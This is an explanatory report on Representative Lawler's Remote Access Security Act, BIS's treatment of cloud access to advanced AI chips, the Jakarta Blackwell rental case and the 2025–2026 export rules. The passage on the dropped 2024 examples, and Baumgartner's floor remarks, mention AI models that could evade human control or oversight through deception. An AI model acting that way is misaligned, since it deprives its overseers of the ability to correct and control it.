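# Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act in the 119th Congress

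## The gap in export law and the bill that stalled in 2024

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Commerce Department control how foreigners use American technology over a network, such as by renting AI chips in a data center abroad. The department already has similar control over shipments of the same technology. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors the bill. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither has become law.

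The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes ECRA as the main authority for US controls on "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which items need a license for which destinations, users and uses. The EAR's Commerce Control List, a catalog of items subject to specific controls, includes Nvidia's most powerful AI chips.

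### What counts as an export

ECRA mostly controls the movement of items. Sending a server from California to Jakarta is an export. Sending it on to Kuala Lumpur is a reexport, and giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within Indonesia is an in-country transfer. ECRA also covers certain activities of US persons, even when no American item is involved. For example, an American needs permission to help with missiles or chemical weapons abroad.

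A chip of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, and a separate rule extends the EAR to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan does. BIS therefore has authority over a rack of Nvidia servers in Jakarta and can penalize the owner for shipping it to Shanghai without a license. But that restriction on shipping doesn't apply when a customer in Shanghai uses the rack over the internet, because the rack stays in Jakarta.

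BIS took this view long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. In October 2008 a company asked it how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new ways of selling computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts an applicant describes. It held that providing computing capacity is a service that falls outside the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the user controlled software or a manual that is not public, only that transfer is an export.

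According to the letter, a cloud provider therefore has no duty to ask a customer's nationality and is not the exporter of whatever the customer's programs produce. The customer gets the main benefit of sending those results abroad, which would normally make it the exporter. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, and a foreign customer is not in the United States. On that reasoning, the results can leave the country without anyone being their exporter.

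BIS did keep one restriction in place. Its rules on US persons cover services as well as goods, so an American cloud provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. This sounds broad, but the company that wrote to BIS had explained that a provider cannot see which application a customer is running, and a provider that cannot see the work and need not ask who is behind it will seldom know anything of the kind. (In 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that renting out chips for AI training could trigger controls of this type.)

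The EAR of 2009 also contained a precedent for controlling remote use of computers. A license exception for computers, called APP, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines in person or through a network. The company argued that the bar made no sense in a cloud, where a job may run on any of many machines. BIS agreed that it did not apply where nobody could tell one system's users from another's.

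BIS issued two more opinions. The first, in January 2011, addressed cloud providers that employ foreign IT staff. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed" export, but BIS concluded that these providers were not deemed exporters of their customers' data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that the opinions to date covered only a limited range of situations and left cloud users responsible for compliance. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then extended the reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends and receives data, but the program stays on the server, so no software is exported. This applied even to certain encryption software used by foreign governments. The export lawyer DeButts (2014) thought the third opinion completed BIS's explanation of how providers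 could lawfully serve customers abroad without an export license.

The 2009 letter was a weak basis for exempting the cloud industry as it later developed. It dealt with customers storing data and running set programs on scattered machines, and BIS warned that different facts could bring different obligations. The position still held for almost eighteen years. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 US export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. The rule that BIS (2026) announced that month narrows this exemption but does not fully remove it.

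### 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta

The best-known example comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation published on November 12, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown, one of whose partners the newspaper quoted, published a notice pointing readers to the article under the same headline, *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). Other outlets reported the findings in enough detail to trace the chips from seller to user.

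Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*, a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Aivres sold 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's top line at the time, for a total of 2,304. Indosat owns and operates the racks in Jakarta. Its customer is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

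The chips went to Jakarta, not to China as PC Gamer's headline claimed, and the legality of the deal depends on that. The seller would have needed a license to deliver the same racks to Shanghai, and President Trump had said that Blackwell chips would not go to China. The shipment to Jakarta was also an export, and BIS could have controlled it, but at the time the rules did not require a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia. BIS added that requirement only in November 2026, for Indonesia and four other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the part of the EAR that names foreign parties subject to extra license requirements. Its remote use of the racks was not an export under the interpretation BIS has held since 2009.

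Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers called the arrangement legal. That was the usual interpretation in 2025, though BIS may no longer share it. The November 2026 rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers those claims significant but contestable.

The reason BIS gave in 2009 for dropping its limits on remote use also fits this case poorly. BIS was thinking of a shifting pool of machines in which no one could tell who was using which machine. INF Tech had access to 32 specific racks in one city, bought by a company that knew its customer.

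Deals like this were not rare. An earlier Journal report, summarized by NDTV, described Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell. His company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later they were running AI workloads for a company in Beijing. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the US government was mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. In November 2026, days after BIS announced its new rule, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The deal's value, given in the headline of The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, was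 50% more than Indosat paid for its racks.

### From the CLOUD AI Act to H.R. 8152

Members of Congress had noticed the gap well before the Jakarta deal. In 2023 Lawler, Republican Rich McCormick of Georgia, and Democrats Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Jasmine Crockett of Texas introduced H.R. 4683, the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act, or CLOUD AI Act. The bill was meant to stop China from remotely using the American chips it cannot buy directly, according to the press release, which the local news site Monsey Scoop ran as *Rep. Lawler Joins Colleagues In Introducing Cloud Ai Act*. The Commerce Department had cut off sales of advanced AI chips to China the year before, and the sponsors argued that remote access was undermining those restrictions. Lawler said that the Chinese Communist Party was already using hardware obtained this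 way for military purposes.

The CLOUD AI Act, which covered one country and one kind of product, did not become law. Lawler tried again on April 29, 2024, with a broader bill, H.R. 8152, the first Remote Access Security Act. It would have amended ECRA to include a general power to control remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous consent on May 16, according to Open States, a site that tracks legislation.

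The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) contains the text that reached the House floor. ECRA directs the President to control the movement of items and the listed activities of US persons. The bill would have extended these controls to remote access to items, wherever they were located, if the President determined that the items warranted it. It limited the term "remote access" to uses that may pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It also amended ten sections of ECRA to add remote access to the provisions on licensing, penalties and enforcement. Two of these amendments mention the *provision* of remote access as well as the access itself, so they would have covered cloud providers as well as their customers.

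The House took the bill up on September 9, 2024 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for measures with wide support that requires a two-thirds majority and limits debate to forty minutes, not all of which members used. Lawler told the House that Chinese companies were remotely using technology covered by export controls, and that this let the Communist Party develop AI and modernize its military with American chips. He said the bill would prohibit all exports of chips, "including through the cloud".

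The bill did not itself prohibit any rentals. The executive branch would still have had to decide which items to control and then write the rules. Lawler's factual claim was also hard to check, because neither his speech nor the 2023 press release named a case of military use. The Jakarta deal came to light a year later, and INF Tech's stated business is finance and health.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the bill with a more guarded argument. He defended the Biden administration's export controls on China and Russia as highly effective, citing as proof that both countries were now looking for ways around them. Evasion suggests that the controls impose a burden, but it is weaker evidence that they work, especially if it succeeds. Meeks said that Chinese companies' remote use of American chips "could" be one way around the controls,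 because the law did not "explicitly" cover it.

Meeks also said that, since the committee vote, the two parties had incorporated feedback from the administration "to appropriately scope the bill" and had named offensive cyber operations against the United States as another end use that export controls should address. The second change appears as a new entry in ECRA's statement of policy. Meeks did not say which words came from the administration's feedback. His remark shows that the Biden administration had a hand in the wording, but he did not say that it endorsed the revised bill.

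No one spoke against the bill, and the House passed it by voice vote, so there is no vote count. It was part of a package of China bills that Speaker Mike Johnson led that month, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024).

The Senate received H.R. 8152 on September 10 and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which handles export controls. Open States lists no hearing, committee vote or floor action after that. Akin wrote in October 2024 that senators had introduced similar legislation, so the idea had some support in the chamber. It is not documented whether the committee objected to the House text or did not get to it in time. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

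## The 2025 bill: what changed in the text and how the House passed it

Lawler reintroduced the bill on April 7, 2025, as H.R. 2683. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2683* (2025) lists three Republicans and two Democrats as his first cosponsors. He started from H.R. 8152 as introduced in April 2024, before members had negotiated any limits, rather than from the version the House passed in September 2024, and he copied its definition of remote access word for word. The main change from that first draft concerned cloud providers. The draft mentioned *providing* remote access in one place, and the new bill mentioned it in nine.

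The Foreign Affairs Committee took the bill up two days later. According to the transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025), Lawler told members that he had worked directly with BIS on the language. He then offered a substitute for his whole text, which he said was meant to address concerns among Democrats. Meeks said that he had secured two of the changes. New regulations would need a national security justification, as in the version the House passed in 2024, and the Commerce Department would have to keep Congress informed about them. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, said that another change would keep innocent companies from being liable for an export violation if someone hacked them.

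Meeks also cited a 2023 Financial Times report that some Chinese AI companies were using cloud providers to reach high-end American chips. The report supports the claim that Chinese companies had access, but not Lawler's further claim that the access was helping China's military.

The committee adopted the substitute by voice vote, and nobody spoke against it. Lawler asked for a recorded vote on sending the bill to the House, and the committee approved it 51–0. The House did not vote on the bill for another nine months. In the meantime, Lawler tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated September 2, already has the definition that the House passed in January 2026. He offered the same definition again in June, in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

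### Three definitions of "remote access"

All three versions concern a foreign person using an item through a network connection from somewhere other than where the item is. They differ in which items and uses count.

| | House-passed text, September 2024 (H.R. 8152) | Introduced text, April 2025 (H.R. 2683) | House-passed text, January 2026 (H.R. 2683) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Items subject to US jurisdiction that are on the Commerce Control List | Any item subject to US jurisdiction | Any item subject to US jurisdiction |
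| Risk test | The use "may pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | None | The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy |
| Examples of risky use | Training certain AI models; using a quantum computer for hacking or other threats; using hacking tools | None | None |
| Other forms of access | None | Any form that the Secretary adds by regulation | None |
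| State of mind | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" |
| Criminal intent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Existing standard preserved |
| Duty to inform Congress | None | None | Yes, before new remote access rules |

The 2026 text restores a risk test and assigns it to the Secretary. The 2024 definition did not name anyone to judge whether a use was risky, although a separate clause required the President to determine that an item warranted controls. In the engrossed text of H.R. 2683, the official text as the House passed it, access counts as "remote access" only after the Secretary has determined that the use could pose a serious risk. The bill does not specify how broad a determination can be, so a Secretary could presumably issue one for all advanced AI chips or several narrow ones for particular customers or purposes.

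The 2024 bill's AI examples were never restored. As printed in the Congressional Record, the 2024 text listed three kinds of AI model whose training could justify control: those that could make it much easier for experts or amateurs to design or acquire weapons of mass destruction, those that could automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities across many targets, and those that could evade human control or oversight through deception. The 2025 bill also dropped an entry on offensive cyber operations that the 2024 text would have added to ECRA's statement of policy, and that Meeks had singled out for praise at the time.

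No member gave a reason for these omissions in the committee or on the House floor. The most likely explanation is that Lawler went back to a draft that had never contained the examples, and Meeks asked for the risk test but not the list. The legal effect is probably small, because the words "such as" made the list illustrative and a Secretary could still base a finding on any of the three dangers. But the list showed which dangers Congress had in mind, and the 2026 text gives the Commerce Department no such guidance.

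Adding the word "negligent" probably narrows the bill, even though it looks harsh. The earlier versions had no state-of-mind requirement, so even access that was nobody's fault could have counted. But the drafting is awkward because the four adjectives, read literally, describe the foreign person's access, and a hacker's access is always purposeful. Mast's reassurance to hacked companies is more convincing if a court applies the words to the company's own conduct. Even then, a company with careless security might count as negligent, though it could argue that it never "provided" access to the hacker.

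### What the amendments do inside ECRA

ECRA's central provision, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, lists two things the President "shall control", the movement of items and the activities of US persons. The bill adds a third, remote access by a foreign person to items subject to US jurisdiction, and a matching duty to regulate that access.

Most of the other amendments add remote access to ECRA's existing provisions. The Commerce Department could require licenses for remote access, and its procedures for license applications would cover applications to provide it. ECRA also places a special licensing duty on US persons "wherever located", which can apply even to items outside the ordinary controls, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile. The bill would extend that duty to remote access and to providing it.

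Violators would face the penalties that ECRA already sets. Under the U.S. Code, only willful violations are crimes, punishable by up to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The bill keeps that standard, so negligence could lead only to civil penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* puts the maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from taking part in exports, and the bill would let it cut off remote access in the same way.

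Like the 2024 bill, this one leaves the rules to the executive branch, so Lawler's earlier promise that cloud exports "will be prohibited" would also overstate what it does. The phrase "shall control" is the best argument in his favor, because it sounds like an order, but it doesn't require a ban. Under ECRA, controlling exports means deciding which ones need permission, and the government can decide that none do. The same phrase already governs physical exports, yet companies could ship advanced chips to Indonesia without a license until November 2026. The 2026 text adds a further step, the Secretary's finding, but sets no deadline for it, so cloud access stays as free as before if the Secretary never makes one.

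Lawler's own description became more accurate. In January 2026 he told the House that the bill gives the Commerce Department "the authority to regulate" controlled items through the cloud. Other summaries still overstated it. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) said the bill would prohibit foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a license. The advocacy group FDD Action, which supports the bill, went further in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), writing that adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology as a result. The group also argued that closing the gap requires know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud providers to establish who their customers are. The House text contains no such rules, although BIS might write some under its new authority.

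### A rental in Malaysia

Suppose a company in Singapore owns a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rents it to an AI developer in Shenzhen. The chips are of US origin and on the Commerce Control List. The developer is a foreign person and uses the chips over the internet. Neither the provider nor the customer is American.

Under current law, ECRA covers the shipment of the chips to Malaysia and any later transfer to another country or owner. BIS has long considered this kind of rental a service, so no general license requirement applied to it before November 2026. The rental could still require a license under the 2025 guidance that Baker McKenzie describes if the AI training might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. The November 2026 rule narrowed the exemption, but a later administration could withdraw that rule without going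 to Congress.

Under the September 2024 text, the chips would qualify because they are on the Commerce Control List. Whether the rental was covered would then depend on what the developer does with them. Training a model that could automate cyberattacks matches one of the listed examples, but running a customer service chatbot is much harder to describe as a serious risk to national security. If the use met the test and the President determined that the chips warranted controls, BIS could write a rule requiring a license.

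Under the April 2025 text, the developer's access would count whatever its purpose, so the chatbot and the hacking model would be treated the same. BIS would still have to write a rule before anyone needed a license, but it would not have to show any risk first. The Secretary could also extend the definition to other forms of access.

Under the January 2026 text, the bill would affect the rental only if the Secretary made a finding. Suppose the Secretary determined that the use of advanced AI chips by companies based in China could pose a serious risk, and BIS then required a license for that use. The Singaporean company could not lawfully rent to the developer without one. On a $10 million contract, the civil fine could reach $20 million. BIS would have to collect that from a foreign company, so the threat of losing access to future American chips might matter more.

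The case gets harder if the developer rents through a shell company in Singapore. A provider that never asked who owned the shell company might be negligent under the 2026 text. That gives providers a reason to investigate their customers, even though the bill does not expressly require it. BIS's rules, or the first case in which it tries to fine a company, would have to settle how much checking is enough.

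### The House vote

The House debated the bill on January 12, 2026, again under suspension of the rules. The Congressional Record shows that four members spoke, all in favor. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who chairs the South and Central Asia Subcommittee, argued that if a Chinese company can't buy a chip, it shouldn't be able to rent it either. He said the bill would give every administration "authority and flexibility", and the text does leave the main decisions to the executive branch.

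Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who led the debate for the Democrats, used much of his time to criticize President Trump. Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule that Amo credited with taking steps against remote access, and had not replaced it. Amo said the bill "demands that the administration act", but the text does not require action, since the Secretary can decline to make a finding. The bill is therefore a limited remedy for the Democrats' complaint, because more authority will not make an unwilling administration restrict remote access.

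The bill applies to a "foreign person" of any nationality, but Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, said it defined remote access as access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He said the activities it was meant to address included surveillance that undermines human rights, the use of offensive hacking tools, and training AI models for weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or evading human oversight. Neither the country list nor these examples are in the text. He correctly explained that if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center, the Commerce Department *could* require a license after determining that the access was a risk.

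Lawler again asked for a recorded vote, and that evening the House passed the bill 369–22, with 39 members not voting. Republicans voted 167–22 in favor and Democrats 202–0, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

None of the 22 opponents explained their vote during the debate. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) shows that they included Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Chip Roy of Texas, Lauren Boebert of Colorado and Andy Biggs of Arizona. Four others, Tim Burchett, Scott Perry, Keith Self and Sheri Biggs, sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee had 52 members and approved the bill 51–0 in April, so at least three of those four had voted for it then. A later change in the text is unlikely to explain their switch, because the substitute had already passed through the committee by that point.

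Twenty of the 22 also voted against the next bill that evening, an extension of duty-free treatment for African imports, so many of them may have been objecting to something broader than export controls on cloud computing. This is weak evidence, because more than 20 other Republicans supported Lawler's bill and then opposed the trade bill.

### Objections to the bill's breadth

The clearest objections came from outside Congress. Coyle (2025), in *HR 2683 Introduced*, a post on a blog about chemical facility security, called the bill "broadly written". He wrote that it would give BIS comprehensive authority over remote access to most devices on the export control list, without making clear how the committee expected BIS to do the job. If anything, he understated its reach, because the House text also covers items, including software, that are subject to US jurisdiction but not on the list.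 A German engineering firm that runs American design software on a distant server could fall within the definition if the Secretary found that this use posed a serious risk.

Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warned that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance operations, which are based on BIS's long-standing interpretation. He expects the companies will need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions, particularly when a customer may have ties to China.

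Baumgartner, a supporter, made a reasonable case for the scope of the power, arguing that if the government can prohibit the export of a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. On that view the breadth is deliberate, because ECRA's authority over physical exports is just as wide and BIS uses only part of it. Baker McKenzie says the required finding of serious risk suggests that the bill may leave some cloud services untouched. That requirement is a real improvement on the April 2025 text, though "could pose" is a low standard, and the department that wants to write a rule would also decide whether the standard had been met.

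The new duty to inform Congress is a weaker safeguard. The Secretary would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee what risk a planned rule addresses, how the rule would address it and how it may affect the US economy. The committees could object before the rule came out, but the bill expressly denies them a veto.

Coyle's question about how BIS would enforce the controls has been answered less fully. Unlike a shipment of servers, a remote rental gives customs officers nothing to inspect at the border, so BIS would depend heavily on what cloud providers know and report about their customers. As Coyle noted, the bill authorizes no new funding for enforcement.

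## The Trump administration's chip export policy and what the bill would add

The House text lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to restrict remote access, so the bill's effect depends on what the administration wants to do about chips. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the administration made possible sales to China that BIS would previously have refused, but it also tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

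### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS said it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster says companies were unsure during that time which parts of the rule still applied, because some restated older BIS guidance.

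BIS issued new guidance on cloud services the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) starts from a finding that access to advanced chips for AI training could help China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Three activities may therefore need a license if the person involved knows that the model is for such a purpose:

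- shipping chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company based in one of those places
- transferring chips that a provider already has, which includes changing their use or their user
- as a US person, providing any support or service that may assist the training.

The guidance covers training a model, not running a finished one. Its effect depends on what counts as knowledge. Read literally, it does not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot. But it warns exporters not to "self-blind". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) also argued that the guidance itself gives companies knowledge that can trigger a license requirement, even though it is not a regulation. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if they had broken no rule.

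The administration first tightened its policy on direct sales and then loosened it. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with Biden-era limits. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra (2026). Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and the H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

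The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would deny such licenses, but it now reviews them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay US orders. For each product, the total computing performance it ships to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent American lab must also test the chips in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for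 testing lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

The January rule also sets conditions on remote use. The exporter has to give BIS a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries, or whose parent company is based in one of them. The buyer has to explain how it will check its customers and keep out military users and blacklisted companies. If it rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the application. It also can't let the barred parties use those models remotely.

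So BIS could already regulate remote use in some detail by attaching conditions to an export license. It could not do this for the racks in Jakarta, because shipping them to Indonesia in 2025 did not require a license.

The new policy kept BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A company in Shenzhen could get case-by-case review for H200s at home, but BIS would normally refuse to let it install the same chips in Malaysia. If it rented them from a Malaysian owner, it usually did not need to apply for a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported in June that BIS had confirmed that the license requirement applies to Chinese companies worldwide. But BIS also said that legitimate data center operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

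### The November 2026 rule on rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on chip rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The license requirement also applies if the data center's customer is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

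"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s and far fewer of the newer Blackwell chips. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta exceed the limit several times over. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centers linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across connected buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

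The owner or operator of a data center also needs a license if the data center starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

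John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That headline overstates the rule's effect, because a Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run finished models for its users. China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

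### The unfinished know-your-customer rule

Commerce had tried a different approach in January 2024, when it proposed know-your-customer rules for the cloud industry. The rules would have required American providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office. The reporting duty was based on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump repealed in January 2025, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The identity checks were based on a separate order on cyberattacks, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. The repeal therefore did not prevent Commerce from finishing that half of the proposal,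 but Commerce had not issued a final rule by the time the House passed Lawler's bill in January 2026.

The administration has instead put customer checks into its chip rules. The January rule requires buyers in China to check their customers, and the November rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. These checks work better for a case like Jakarta than the 2024 proposal would have, because the proposal covered American cloud services and Indosat is an Indonesian company renting out its own machines. But the chip rules don't create a general duty for American providers to identify the foreigners who use their data centers in the United States.

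### What BIS can reach without the bill

BIS can already restrict many rentals by controlling the movement and use of chips or the conduct of Americans. The bill would let it control remote access itself.

| | Existing end-use and US-person controls, as explained in May 2025 | November 2026 rule | House-passed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Moving chips or changing their use; support by US persons | Moving chips or changing their use | Remote access, or providing it, if BIS writes a rule |
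| Whose access | Companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | The same, including their foreign subsidiaries | Any foreign person |
| Purpose | AI training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Any, except commercial recommender systems | Any use that the Secretary finds could pose a serious risk |
| Amount | Any | More than 12 million TPP | Any, unless BIS sets a threshold |
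| Items | Advanced chips and servers | Advanced chips and servers, with related software and technology | Any item subject to US jurisdiction |

The bill may make the biggest practical difference inside the United States. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia. The November rule, which BIS describes as covering overseas data centers, does not seem to apply, because the chips never leave the country. The American provider would need a license if it knew it was assisting military intelligence or weapons work, but probably not if the developer was training a commercial chatbot. Under the bill, BIS could require a license in either case, once the Secretary had made the necessary finding. BIS could also regulate remote use of design software or quantum computers, which the November rule does not cover.

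The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for BIS's authority over rentals. For chips already in a data center, BIS relies on its power over in-country transfers, which it takes to include changes of use. It therefore treats taking on a large Chinese customer as a change in how the data center's chips are used. The data center could reply that the use hasn't changed, because it rented out its chips before and still does. BIS has a good answer, since ECRA also lets it take any other action that is needed to carry out the law and not otherwise prohibited. But BIS's 2009 opinion that cloud computing is a service would support the data center's case.

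Naming remote access in ECRA would mostly settle this dispute for future rentals, but it might make cases about past rentals harder for BIS to win. A company accused of breaking the law before the bill passed could argue that Congress would not have needed to add the power if BIS already had it.

The bill would do less to make the policy last, because it sets no minimum level of control. A future Secretary could withdraw a rule issued under the bill as easily as one issued under current law.

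### Selling chips while restricting rentals

The administration will let Nvidia apply to sell H200s to a company in Shenzhen, but it now restricts how much computing power that company can rent in Malaysia. For some chips, these two policies contradict each other.

Allowing H200 sales while blocking large Blackwell rentals is consistent if the aim is to let China have older chips but not the newest ones. Rental limits also protect the conditions on sales. Without them, Chinese companies could get around the cap on exports to China by renting as many H200s as they liked in neighboring countries, and the government would lose its 25% cut of sales.

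The administration's export policy and the bill conflict when BIS treats the same chip more strictly as a rental than as a sale. The United States can't take back an H200 once it is in Shenzhen, but a data center in Malaysia can cut off a customer in minutes. The US government can also pressure the data center by threatening its future supply of chips. Inspections are easier outside China too. The Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce agents, working with Singapore's police, had carried out on-site checks at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. If the administration is willing to sell H200s to a Chinese company, it has little security reason to stop the company from renting them abroad under similar conditions.

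Because BIS will review large rentals case by case, it can avoid this conflict by approving H200 rentals on roughly the same terms as sales. The bill would raise the same problem, because a Secretary who found that remote use of H200s by Chinese companies "could pose a serious risk" would have to explain why Commerce was licensing sales of the chip to those companies. The Secretary could answer that the sale conditions control the risk, but that would support putting the same conditions on rentals rather than banning them.

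Whether the sales are a good idea is a separate dispute. Supporters argue that Chinese developers will use somebody's chips, and that the United States is better off if they use Nvidia's. Developers who build their software around Nvidia's products find it expensive to switch, and money spent on Nvidia does not go to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, said in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

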